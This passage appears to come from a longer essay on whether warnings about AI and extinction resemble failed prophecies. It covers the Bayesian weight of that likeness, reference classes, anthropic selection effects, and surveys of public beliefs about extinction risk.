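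Kelly may overstate his case slightly. He accepts that the members stood by the new message for several days. Martin and the Laugheads kept believing in psychic messages from space for years, and he found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted. He doesn't count this as persistence, because the psychologists' claim concerned the failed prophecy and not flying saucers in general. That standard is reasonable but strict. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a report by the science news site The Debrief that not everyone thinks Kelly's findings completely overturn the older view. The theory of cognitive dissonance, which the book helped to launch, also has support from laboratory experiments that Kelly did not re-examine. But because the group was so small and included so many researchers, one of whom steered it, the case can't show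 how believers behave when left to themselves.

Better studies of other groups had already failed to find the burst of recruiting. In 1962 Hardyck and Braden reported that a group of Pentecostals kept their beliefs after a predicted disaster did not arrive, but did not set out to convert others. Balch and colleagues found in 1983 that a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm after a prediction failed. Jehovah's Witnesses survived several failed predictions, but two studies found that they won fewer converts afterwards. Scholars who argue that movements usually survive have tended to study the survivors, because dissolved groups are hard to find. J. Gordon Melton, a scholar of religion, cited five groups as evidence of survival. According to Kelly, two of them had disintegrated at once, one had lost most of its strength, and nobody can establish what became of another.

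Both people who warn about AI and their critics have relied on *When Prophecy Fails*. An online post, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, points out that Yudkowsky used the book as a source for an essay on how groups become more extreme. He argued that doubters leave after a failure, so those who remain are more fervent on average. The average can rise this way without any individual becoming more fervent. For example, if a group has five members whose conviction is 2 out of 10 and five whose conviction is 8, the average is 5. If the five doubters leave, it rises to 8.

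## Does likeness to failed prophecy count against a warning?

Critics of today's warnings can argue from the failure of past prophecies alone, without knowing how believers behave after a date passes. Ryan Briggs pointed out that many people have predicted the end of the world, or its total upheaval by godlike beings, and that as far as anyone knows they have always been wrong. He thinks that warnings about AI closely match these prophecies. If they do, the long run of failures looks like evidence, whether strong or weak, against the warnings. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* disputes Briggs's argument.

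### When a belief's origin matters

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of arguing that smoking bans are wrong because Nazi Germany had one.

The origin of a belief matters if people would have come to hold it whether or not it was true. Someone who flips a coin to decide what to believe has no justification for the resulting belief. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, calls such processes "off track". To use this idea against warnings about AI, a critic needs two premises: that people expect a catastrophe because they absorbed the story of the apocalypse, and that absorbing it has no connection with whether AI is dangerous.

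The second premise is plausible, but the first is hard to establish. By Kahane's standard, the story must explain the belief so fully that evidence about AI plays no part in it. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no objection to relativity. Similarly, someone may begin studying AI because of stories about the end of the world and then find good reasons to worry about it.

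Even if both premises hold, they show only that the believers lack justification. The belief may still be true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions. We can infer that a belief is false from its source only if that source is wrong much more often than it is right. Klement thinks such sources are rare, but suggests astrologers who make very detailed predictions as an example. A prophet who names the day of the end is another, because almost any single day will be wrong. A warning that AI could cause a catastrophe at some point this century is much less specific, so the failure of prophets who named a day counts for less against it.

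Critics of the warnings may also have motives unrelated to whether the warnings are true, such as money invested in the technology or a wish not to be frightened. Kahane notes that debunking explanations can apply to both sides of a dispute.

Historians of ideas have had a similar argument about the modern belief in progress. According to Moynihan's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that this belief was illegitimate because it was Christian expectation of the end in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people came to believe in progress because the end kept failing to arrive, which left them free to see history as their own work. But they then asked too much of the new idea, such as an account of history's purpose, because Christianity had taught them to expect one. Moynihan thinks something similar may be happening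 with AI, and he sees it in the hope that a machine with the right values would settle every question for ever. He still insists that AI may be extremely dangerous. Blumenberg's way of tracing a belief's history is more useful than Löwith's because it helps us find the parts of a forecast that go beyond the evidence.

### What the likeness is worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new piece of evidence on a probability. If "likeness" means that people describe a danger in apocalyptic terms, the rule is

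P(real, given likeness) = P(likeness, if real) × P(real) ÷ P(likeness)

where P(likeness) covers real dangers and false alarms together. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that 5% of warnings concern real dangers, and that people describe half of the real dangers and nine tenths of the false alarms in apocalyptic terms. Out of 1,000 warnings, 50 are then real and 950 are false. Of the real ones, 25 sound apocalyptic, and so do 855 of the false ones. A warning that sounds apocalyptic therefore has a probability of 25 ÷ 880, or about 2.8%, of being real.

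If people describe real dangers and false alarms in these terms equally often, the probability stays at 5%. That assumption may be closer to the truth for the largest dangers, since an accurate description of a full-scale nuclear war would also sound like Revelation. The likeness is better evidence of a false alarm when it involves details the danger does not require, such as a chosen few who survive or a perfect world afterwards.

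The drop from 5% to 2.8% is also small compared with the change direct evidence can make. Suppose a test of an AI system gives a result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. That result would raise an estimate of 2.8% to about 23%, and one of 5% to about 34%. Critics who started as low as 5% because past prophecies had failed have already taken the likeness into account, and should not count it again.

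### Which failures to count

The starting figure depends on the reference class, the set of past cases with which someone compares the new one. A simple way to turn a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession:

estimate = (warnings that came true + 1) ÷ (all warnings + 2)

The added numbers keep the estimate above zero after a run of failures. The counts below are invented because nobody has a complete list for any of these classes.

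If the class is religious predictions of the end of the world, and 200 have failed and none has succeeded, the estimate is 1 ÷ 202, or about 0.5%. But many of these prophets relied on the same few passages of Daniel and Revelation, so their failures are not 200 separate tests. The failures are also good evidence that religious methods of dating the end are unreliable, but this has little bearing on the risk from engineered viruses.

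Secular forecasts of disaster are a closer comparison. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed far fewer, partly because farmers had adopted higher-yielding crops. If 2 out of 20 such forecasts came roughly true, the estimate would be 3 ÷ 22, or about 14%.

A third possible class contains dangers that experts could trace to a physical mechanism. Yudkowsky recalls, in the book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited, that Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" when the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a chain reaction could be used to build nuclear weapons. Szilard was right. If 4 out of 10 such dangers turned out to be real, the estimated chance that the technology can do enormous harm, as nuclear weapons can, would be 5 ÷ 12, or about 42%. The chance of extinction would be lower.

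In these examples, the choice of class changes the starting estimate more than eightyfold, while the likeness to prophecy reduces it by less than half. People can also easily choose a class that gives the answer they want. Ehrlich's forecast, for example, could go in either of the last two classes, because he too had a mechanism. He thought the population was outgrowing the food supply.

Researchers have collected cases of regulators who worried too much or too little, but these do not settle whether likeness to failed prophecy counts against a warning. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) started with 88 cases that people had called false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner write that most cases in the European *Late lessons from early warnings* reports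 are dangers that somebody had warned of but nobody had acted to prevent. Neither collection gives the share of warnings that come true, because the first began with a search for false alarms and the second is about lessons learned too late.

Some writers compare the present generation with all other human beings instead. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* uses the share of all humans ever born who are alive now, roughly 7%, as a measure of how surprised people should be if the apocalypse came in their lifetime. According to the essay, this is not the probability that it will, since the end could be millions of years away, after trillions more births.

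The doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter originated and the philosopher John Leslie developed, is meant to go further. Suppose an urn is equally likely to hold ten numbered balls or a million, and somebody draws number 7. That draw is 100,000 times as likely from the smaller set, so the urn almost certainly holds ten. Carter and Leslie treat a person's place in the order of human births as a draw of this kind. Being about the 60 billionth human is ten million times as likely if there will be 100 billion humans in all as it is if there will be a billion billion. On this reasoning, a reader who first gave the shorter future a probability of 1 in 1,000 would raise it to about 99.99%.

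This argument is suspicious because it produces near certainty without any information about a particular danger. Ćirković also doubts it, partly because it depends on who counts as a member of the class. He concludes that applying it to humanity's actual situation may be a mistake.

### Survivors and clean records

The fact that none of the dangers in these classes has killed everyone is less reassuring than it sounds, because only survivors can look at the evidence. Ćirković's own chapter of the 2008 book is about the distortions this causes, which are called observation selection effects. He calls it a fallacy to argue, as people often do, that there is little need to worry about extinction because it has not happened in the last thousand or million years.

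If 100 worlds each face a 1% risk of extinction per century, about 97 of them still have people after three centuries (100 × 0.99³). If the risk is 50%, only 12 or 13 do (100 × 0.5³). But in every surviving world, safe or dangerous, people look back on three centuries without an extinction, so a historian in one of the dangerous worlds could easily conclude that it was safe.

The same thing can happen with disasters that some people survive. Let P be the chance of a huge volcanic eruption in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. (The chapter introduces Q as the chance of extinction, but its equations only make sense if Q is the chance of survival.) If humanity is still here, the probability that an eruption happened in that period is

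PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is about 9%, although the true chance of an eruption was 50%. The deadlier the eruptions, the fewer of them survivors will find in their past.

Ćirković uses this to attack a well-known argument about particle colliders. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a collider could trigger a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy the Earth and everything around it. They thought not, because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and the Moon at much higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without triggering one. Ćirković replies that observers anywhere would find no such collapse in their past, however common collapses were.

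In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) avoid this problem by using the ages of planets as evidence. Earth-like planets in the habitable part of the galaxy are on average about 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. If disasters often sterilised whole regions of space, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, and it would be odd to find ourselves on a late one. According to Ćirković's summary, they conclude that such disasters happen at most about once in a billion years.

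A clean record may still be evidence of safety. Someone who was undecided between the two kinds of world, and who counted their own survival as evidence, should favour the safer kind by 97 to 12.5, or nearly 8 to 1. Philosophers dispute whether one may count survival this way. If we take the observer's existence for granted, a clean record is certain in both kinds of world and so favours neither.

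Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that our existence does count as evidence. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had any other. His example is a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only large fish. Normally her catch is no evidence about small fish. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Likewise, humanity's survival over so many generations is evidence that deadly eruptions are rare.

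In the volcano example, suppose people have lived through eleven periods and one eruption, and the chance of an eruption in each period is either 50% or 1 in 11. Given that people survived, the single eruption favours the higher figure by about 4 to 1, because survivors would expect to find few eruptions even if they were common. This is the effect Ćirković describes. But people would be about 280 times as likely to survive all eleven periods if the lower figure were correct. Together, the two effects favour the lower figure by about 72 to 1, which is also the result of an ordinary count of eruptions with no correction for survival.

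Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She can treat the Earth's survival as evidence of low risk, since no selection effect applies to her. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything about its history that she knows. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see why that should change anyone's estimate of the risk from volcanoes. A participant in the online discussion of *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* replied to a similar argument that people can observe that they are alive but never that they are dead. This is true, but by Thomas's reasoning it does not matter, because Jack still has the evidence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also argues against correcting the count, though its author is "extremely uncertain". Thomas admits that part of his case, how to reason when the number of observers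 depends on the disaster, is controversial.

People who defend the selection effect don't necessarily expect a natural disaster soon. *A Pin and a Balloon* accepts that survival has misled people, and estimates that correcting for this would shorten the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which would still leave millions of years. The paper warns that a disaster may be overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon.

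A clean record is weak evidence about new technologies for the simpler reason that it is short. Ćirković applies his argument mainly to natural hazards, because there are hardly any statistics on human-made ones. Humans have survived natural hazards for about 200,000 years. In a model that Thomas discusses, that record favours a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by a million to one. But people have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years, and have not yet lived with a superintelligence. If the yearly risk of a nuclear war that killed everyone were 1%, humanity would have had about a 44% chance of surviving so far, and if it were 0.1%, about 92%. The record therefore favours the lower risk by only 2 to 1.

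*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* takes the selection effect much further, suggesting that "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job". This is hard to believe, because if such preachers were often right, people would be very unlikely to have survived so many of them. On Thomas's view, that survival is strong evidence against the preachers. One commenter adds that, as far as scientists can tell, humanity has had few near misses, if any.

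### Higher stakes and a lower bar

A reader may still have only a rough idea of how likely a danger is. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that this can be enough, because the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher, was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as "fearmongering narratives". He also cites a Washington Post article that quoted critics who said such claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

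Many institutions already adjust their standard of proof to how much harm a mistake would do. Emergency doctors treat many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing one would be much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is worse. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers later told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. The day before the launch, engineers who worked on the seals argued for hours that it would be too cold to fly, and managers overruled them.

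Price suggests a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. It should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. Even the estimate of 0.5% from failed religious predictions is 50,000 times higher than that. If Price's standard is right, likeness to failed prophecy could never be enough to dismiss a warning about AI.

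This principle may seem to require taking every prediction of doom seriously. Joshua Mhlakela's prediction of the Rapture in September 2025 also concerned the fate of all humanity, and anyone can make a prediction with even higher stakes. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing over one's wallet. Price calls the objection reasonable but answers that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the probabilities experts claim in the case of AI are far from tiny.

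These answers partly distinguish AI from the Rapture, but they do so by relying on the experts rather than the stakes. The *Challenger* engineers were experts on the part that failed. Price admits that the link is less direct for AI, and that there are leading scientists on both sides. Someone who knows how to build an AI system may also not be good at predicting its effects on the world. Critics doubt the probability estimates too. If those estimates are sound, an ordinary calculation of expected value would already justify concern, without a special rule for high stakes. And all dangers that could kill everyone have the same stakes for people now alive, so the stakes are no help in deciding which to examine first.

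The objection loses much of its force if one separates examining a danger from giving up a technology. A response is worth its cost if the probability of disaster is higher than

cost of the response ÷ (harm × chance that the response prevents it)

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion. A $10 million study with a 1 in 10 chance of leading to a remedy is worthwhile if the probability of the disaster is above 1 in 100,000. Giving up a technology worth $1 trillion, even if that would certainly prevent the disaster, is worthwhile only if the probability is above 10%. So a society can examine many warnings without obeying all of them, and a warning that gives a date but no mechanism takes very little time to examine.

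When people feared that the heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven in New York State might destroy the Earth, a technical report by physicists examined three ways this could happen: a collapse of the vacuum, a black hole, and a "strangelet", a form of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The laboratory then began experiments with the collider in 2000.

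## How likely and how important the public thinks extinction is

A study like the one at Brookhaven costs little, but larger precautions are expensive, and voters in a democracy influence how much governments spend on them. Since Yudkowsky wrote his chapter, psychologists have run several studies of what people think about human extinction. Most participants say that extinction is possible and would be bad, but few treat it as the most urgent problem, and their answers change a good deal with the wording of the question.

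### Estimates for this century

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys and two experiments. The surveys covered 185 Americans in July 2022, 143 people in China in February 2023 and another 251 Americans in March 2024. The experiments had 1,000 and 568 American participants. Everyone came from online panels, so their answers may not match those of either country as a whole.

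The median estimate of the probability that humanity goes extinct this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, though the difference could be due to chance. About three quarters of respondents in each survey put it at 1% or more. The averages were much higher (20% in the first American survey and 22.5% in China) because some people gave very high figures. The American median is close to the 6% that a panel of experts gave in a forecasting tournament. Many people probably had nuclear war in mind. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% of Americans chose nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction, compared with 34% for climate change and 26% for a pandemic.

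Between 66% and 70% of participants in the three surveys said that extinction within a century would be bad, between 7% and 9% said it would be good, and about a quarter said neither. People like those Yudkowsky met, who doubted that humanity deserves to survive, are therefore a small minority. The larger neutral group is harder to explain.

Few participants were fatalists in Hughes's sense. In the first American survey, 92.4% said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. Participants in the second survey thought that governments and companies could do more than ordinary citizens. When asked who could reduce the risk meaningfully, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave governments an average of 5.8, companies 4.9 and ordinary citizens 3.0.

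### The question alone and the question in a list

In the first American survey, 62.7% of participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median participant thought 11% of the world's income should go towards it, and guessed 2% already does. The world spends roughly 11% of its income on health care, which suggests that people were not thinking about what they would have to give up.

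In the second American survey, participants ranked eight issues by importance, and extinction came sixth, with an average position of 5.3. Healthcare (2.6), poverty (2.8), education (3.5), homelessness (4.2) and law and order (5.1) ranked higher, while transportation (5.9) and car crashes (6.7) ranked lower. Putting extinction above car crashes makes sense given the participants' own estimates of extinction risk, since an American's lifetime chance of dying in a crash is about 1%. According to a magazine article discussed in Sandman (2016), an essay on risk communication, the average person's risk of dying in a car crash is less than a fifth of their risk of dying in an extinction event.

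People disagreed widely about where to rank extinction. The standard deviation of its position, which measures how far answers spread around the average, was 2.7, compared with the 2.3 expected if everyone had placed it at random. So a fair number of people must have put it near the top, and many others at or near the bottom.

It is easy to agree that something should come first when the question mentions nothing else, and some of the people who agreed might have said the same about healthcare. The two surveys also had different participants, nearly two years apart, so the contrast between them could partly reflect who took part. But answers within the first survey also contradict each other. Participants stated how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became the very highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, and 71.4%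 of the Americans and 64.3% of the Chinese gave a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk.

At most 28.6% of the Americans gave figures that would put extinction first, although 62.7% had agreed that it should come first. So at least 34.1% (62.7 − 28.6) agreed with the statement but gave figures that contradicted it.

### Two attempts to change priorities

If people judge how urgent extinction is by comparing its probability with a threshold, lowering the threshold should make extinction seem more urgent. Coleman and colleagues tested this in January 2023 with 1,000 Americans. One group first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people if it happened. They said how likely it would have to be for reducing it to become society's highest priority, then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. The other group answered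 only the question about the world. This is a version of the method charities use when they ask about one child before asking about a group.

The median threshold for extinction was 20% among people who had not considered the city and 9.5% among those who had. Fewer people who had considered the city set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk (62.7%, compared with 75.1%). All participants then rated whether limited resources should go to preventing extinction or to each of five current issues, from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour extinction). The averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

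Even the lower threshold is very high when measured in expected deaths. A 9.5% chance of 8 billion people dying amounts to 760 million deaths on average.

The second experiment, in March 2023, tested whether people fail to use expected value because nobody has taught them how. One group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to estimate the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, and to multiply the two. In one example, a volcanic eruption was unlikely but could kill thousands of people if a society didn't prepare for it, and the possible harm was large enough to justify the cost of preparing. The group then did three practice problems with feedback, and 85.4% of them got at least two right. The researchers told them to use the same reasoning in the rest of the study. A control group had no training.

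The training did not change people's priorities, which averaged −0.69 with it and −0.68 without. It did not significantly change the threshold either (a median of 20% with training and 22% without). But the median estimate of the risk was 5% with training and 12% without, perhaps because practice with small probabilities had made people readier to give small answers. Because these estimates were lower, the share of people whose threshold exceeded their estimate was higher with training (77.0% compared with 60.9%), the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

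Between them, the experiments lowered both the threshold and the estimate that people were supposed to compare. A lower threshold should have made extinction more urgent and a lower estimate less urgent, but priorities did not change in either case. The samples were too small to rule out a shift of less than about a third of a point. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known how to apply the training to extinction, may already have reasoned in roughly that way, or may have fairly fixed priorities.

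Calling people's priorities "fixed" seems too strong, because they differed a great deal between the two experiments. On average, people slightly favoured reducing the risk of extinction over the current issues in the first experiment, but favoured the current issues in the second. The control groups differed by 1.2 points, about twelve times the effect of the city question, though both samples came from the same online panel two months apart. The order of the questions may explain the difference. In the first experiment, everyone had just read about a risk that would kill the whole world, and they estimated how likely extinction was only after choosing priorities. In the second, they estimated it first. So the claim that the public ranks extinction low depends heavily on one list of eight issues.

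### Extinction compared with near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys the whole future. He expected most people to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe, and reduced the deaths in the smaller one to 80% so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, 80% dead and everyone dead. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Schubert and colleagues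 counted people who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Parfit was right about most people. Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers then tried other versions of the question on separate groups:

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
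|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The zebra and sterility versions were meant to make people feel less for the victims and so think less about immediate suffering. Both raised the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, although the effect of sterility in the American sample was small enough that it could be due to chance.

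Most people's answer to the plain version is not an example of scope neglect. If 8 billion people are alive, a catastrophe that kills 80% of them kills 6.4 billion, and killing the rest adds 1.6 billion, so someone who counts only deaths should find the first difference four times as large. This calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and philosophers disagree about how much those people matter. The public seems unsure too. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans in an earlier survey whether an additional happy person makes the world better, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

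Roughly twice as many people found extinction uniquely bad when reminded that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing everyone. This suggests that some people had not thought about the future. But the researchers also asked them to "please remember" the long-term consequences, which may have hinted at the desired answer. In a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that people's views on the subject may be relatively unstable.

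The utopian version had the largest effect. It promised a very long future without wars, crime or sadness, so people reasonably thought survival mattered more. In the earlier survey, people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.51). On average, participants in that survey expected a future only slightly better than the present. Many people who gave the ordinary answer to the plain version may therefore have considered the future and not expected much from it.

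The smaller groups did not always see the question in the same way either. A third of the Oxford students who read the plain version ranked the outcomes in some other order, so their figure of 37% is based on only 65 people. The figure of 86% is based on 28 people.

Most of the public, then, cares more about the number of dead than about the distinction Bostrom and Ćirković drew between existential risks and lesser global catastrophes. This may explain why people don't give extinction a special status, but not why they would rank it below homelessness, since even a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity would be terrible enough to rank higher.

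### How much the numbers mean

People may have no settled opinion about extinction and make up an answer when asked. If so, their answers should depend on the format of the question, contradict one another and have little connection with how people behave.

People's estimates depend on the format of the question. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the forecasting tournament, also asked 912 American college graduates how likely extinction was by 2100, and the median estimate was 5%. They later asked members of the same group to fill in the missing number in "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median estimate was then 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The examples may have pulled the answers down, as the wheel did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, while the percentage format may push answers up because people rarely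 think of percentages below 1. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events.

Separate surveys also disagree. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a median estimate of about 15% for extinction caused by AI alone by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. That median is three times the American median for extinction from all causes in Coleman and colleagues' surveys, even though extinction from AI cannot be more likely than extinction from any cause. People may be thinking of different events. About a third of 1,409 Americans in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* agreed that the world would end in their lifetime, but the lead researcher, Matthew Billet, told DW that some people mean the transformation of civilisation,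 sometimes into a utopia.

The answers are still informative. British and American participants responded similarly to most of Schubert and colleagues' questions, and people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause were about four times as likely as the general public to find extinction uniquely bad. This links the answers to behaviour, although such people have often read Parfit's argument and may have recognised the question. It seems best to trust the answers about what is good or bad more than the percentages, and to give almost no weight to the difference between 5% and 15%.

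### What voters say about AI

Most polls about AI measure worry rather than probability estimates, so they avoid the problem with percentages. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI off their list, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. The title's "don't care" is an exaggeration, because the poll can't distinguish a voter who would have put AI third from one who never thinks about it.

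The alarm of September 2026 followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Eight days later, the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) put the figure at 63%. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. Concern had been rising before the alarm. YouGov (2025) reported that more Americans feared AI would end the human race than in March of that year.

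Given these figures, simple denial probably doesn't explain the lack of action. Some people dismiss extinction, perhaps including the quarter of Coleman and colleagues' participants who put its probability below 1%, but they are a minority.

Public concern about extinction falls short of panic. Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not to stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. Ordinary harms also concerned more people than extinction did in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, where 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about its effect on privacy, and 41% that some technology would end the human race.

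### Why extinction may rank low

If scope neglect were the main cause of the low ranking, people should rank extinction higher when they have a smaller disaster to compare it with. The city question, which gave them that comparison, halved the threshold but had no detectable effect on their priorities. People had therefore probably been neglecting scale to some extent, but scope neglect explains the high thresholds better than it explains the low ranking.

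People may also distrust small probabilities and ignore a danger until it seems quite likely. This would explain why they set thresholds of 20% to 40%, and why a lesson on the importance of unlikely disasters did not lower them. But this explanation also implies that people who think extinction is likely will give it priority, and almost none of the voters in Jain's poll who thought it likely did.

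A related problem is that people may not respond enough to probabilities even when they know them. In Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, participants divided an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent dangers. Because any one of the dangers would be a disaster, the aim was to maximise the chance of surviving all three:

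chance of surviving all = (chance of surviving danger 1) × (chance of surviving danger 2) × (chance of surviving danger 3)

If the chances of surviving two dangers are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% is better than doubling the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6% (0.09 × 0.40) rather than 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80). In the first experiment, 783 Americans noticed which dangers the money would reduce most, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the dangers that people were least likely to survive.

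The mistake would matter much less at the probabilities the public actually gives. Suppose one danger has a 5% chance of killing everyone and another has a 1% chance, and the money can lower either by one percentage point. Spending it on the first gives a 95.04% chance of surviving both (0.96 × 0.99), and spending it on the second gives 95% (0.95 × 1). So when extinction is fairly unlikely, looking mainly at what the money can achieve is a good rule.

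The same rule may explain the ranking. A society can usually see what it gets for money spent on healthcare or poverty, but few people could say how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk of extinction. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that someone might think the risk can be reduced, but by too little to justify much investment, or might doubt that anyone can identify measures that work. Neither of their experiments changed people's beliefs about whether spending would help, which would explain why priorities stayed the same.

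Participants may also care more about people who are suffering now than about future generations, a possibility Coleman and colleagues say they did not examine rigorously. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) makes a similar, practical argument that campaigners will win more public support for regulating AI by talking about jobs, relationships and mental health than about catastrophe. But concern for the living cannot by itself justify the low ranking. The American participants' median estimate was a 5% chance of extinction this century, which amounts to 400 million expected deaths (0.05 × 8 billion), and many of the victims would be people alive today or their children.

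So whether the ranking is reasonable depends on what precautions can achieve for their cost. Reducing the risk from 5% to 4.99% would save 800,000 lives on average. That would be much better value than most healthcare spending if it cost $1 billion, but poor value if it cost $10 trillion. A survey could test the ranking directly by asking people to compare a specific precaution, with its cost and effect on the risk stated, with a hospital programme of known cost and benefit. ORI plans to ask Americans about such trade-offs with other global problems in *The End of the World*, a project that the US National Science Foundation is funding until 2028.

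## Does expecting the end make people act, give up or turn on others?

People's support for precautions may depend on what kind of end to the world they expect. A Christian who expects God to end it next year and an engineer who expects a machine to do so may both feel that time is short, but only the engineer has an obvious reason to try to prevent it. Most earlier surveys covered only whether people thought the end was near. Matthew Billet, whose survey found that about a third of Americans expected the end within their lifetimes, also asked them what would cause it, how much they could influence it, and whether it would be good or bad.

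### Five beliefs about the end

Billet, White and colleagues ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada to build a questionnaire about the end of the world (*End of world beliefs are common*, 2026). The questionnaire measures five beliefs separately: that the end is close, that humans will cause it, that God or another supernatural force will cause it, that the respondent has some control over it, and that it will turn out to be good. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), the questionnaire has 25 items, and the beliefs it measures are distinct from general pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death.

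The main survey, in mid-2025, had 1,409 American participants, who were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims or people with no religion. The researchers published their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data. Each participant read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). They then said how severe the risk was, how much of its harm they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. The three extreme actions, quoted by Felton (2026) in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, were devoting 10% of the country's GDP to the problem (roughly $3 trillion a year), imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

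The table gives the main results, with the nearest idea in Hughes's account of millennialism.

| Belief about the end | People who held it more strongly | Nearest idea in Hughes |
|---|---|---|
| It is close | saw the risk as more severe and gave more support to extreme action | none, since any of his types may expect it soon |
| Humans will cause it | saw the risk as more severe and gave more support to extreme action | Joy's warning about new technologies |
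| God or another supernatural force will cause it | gave less support to extreme action | premillennialism and fatalist passivity |
| I have some control over it | tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action | postmillennialism |
| It will be good | tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action | utopianism |

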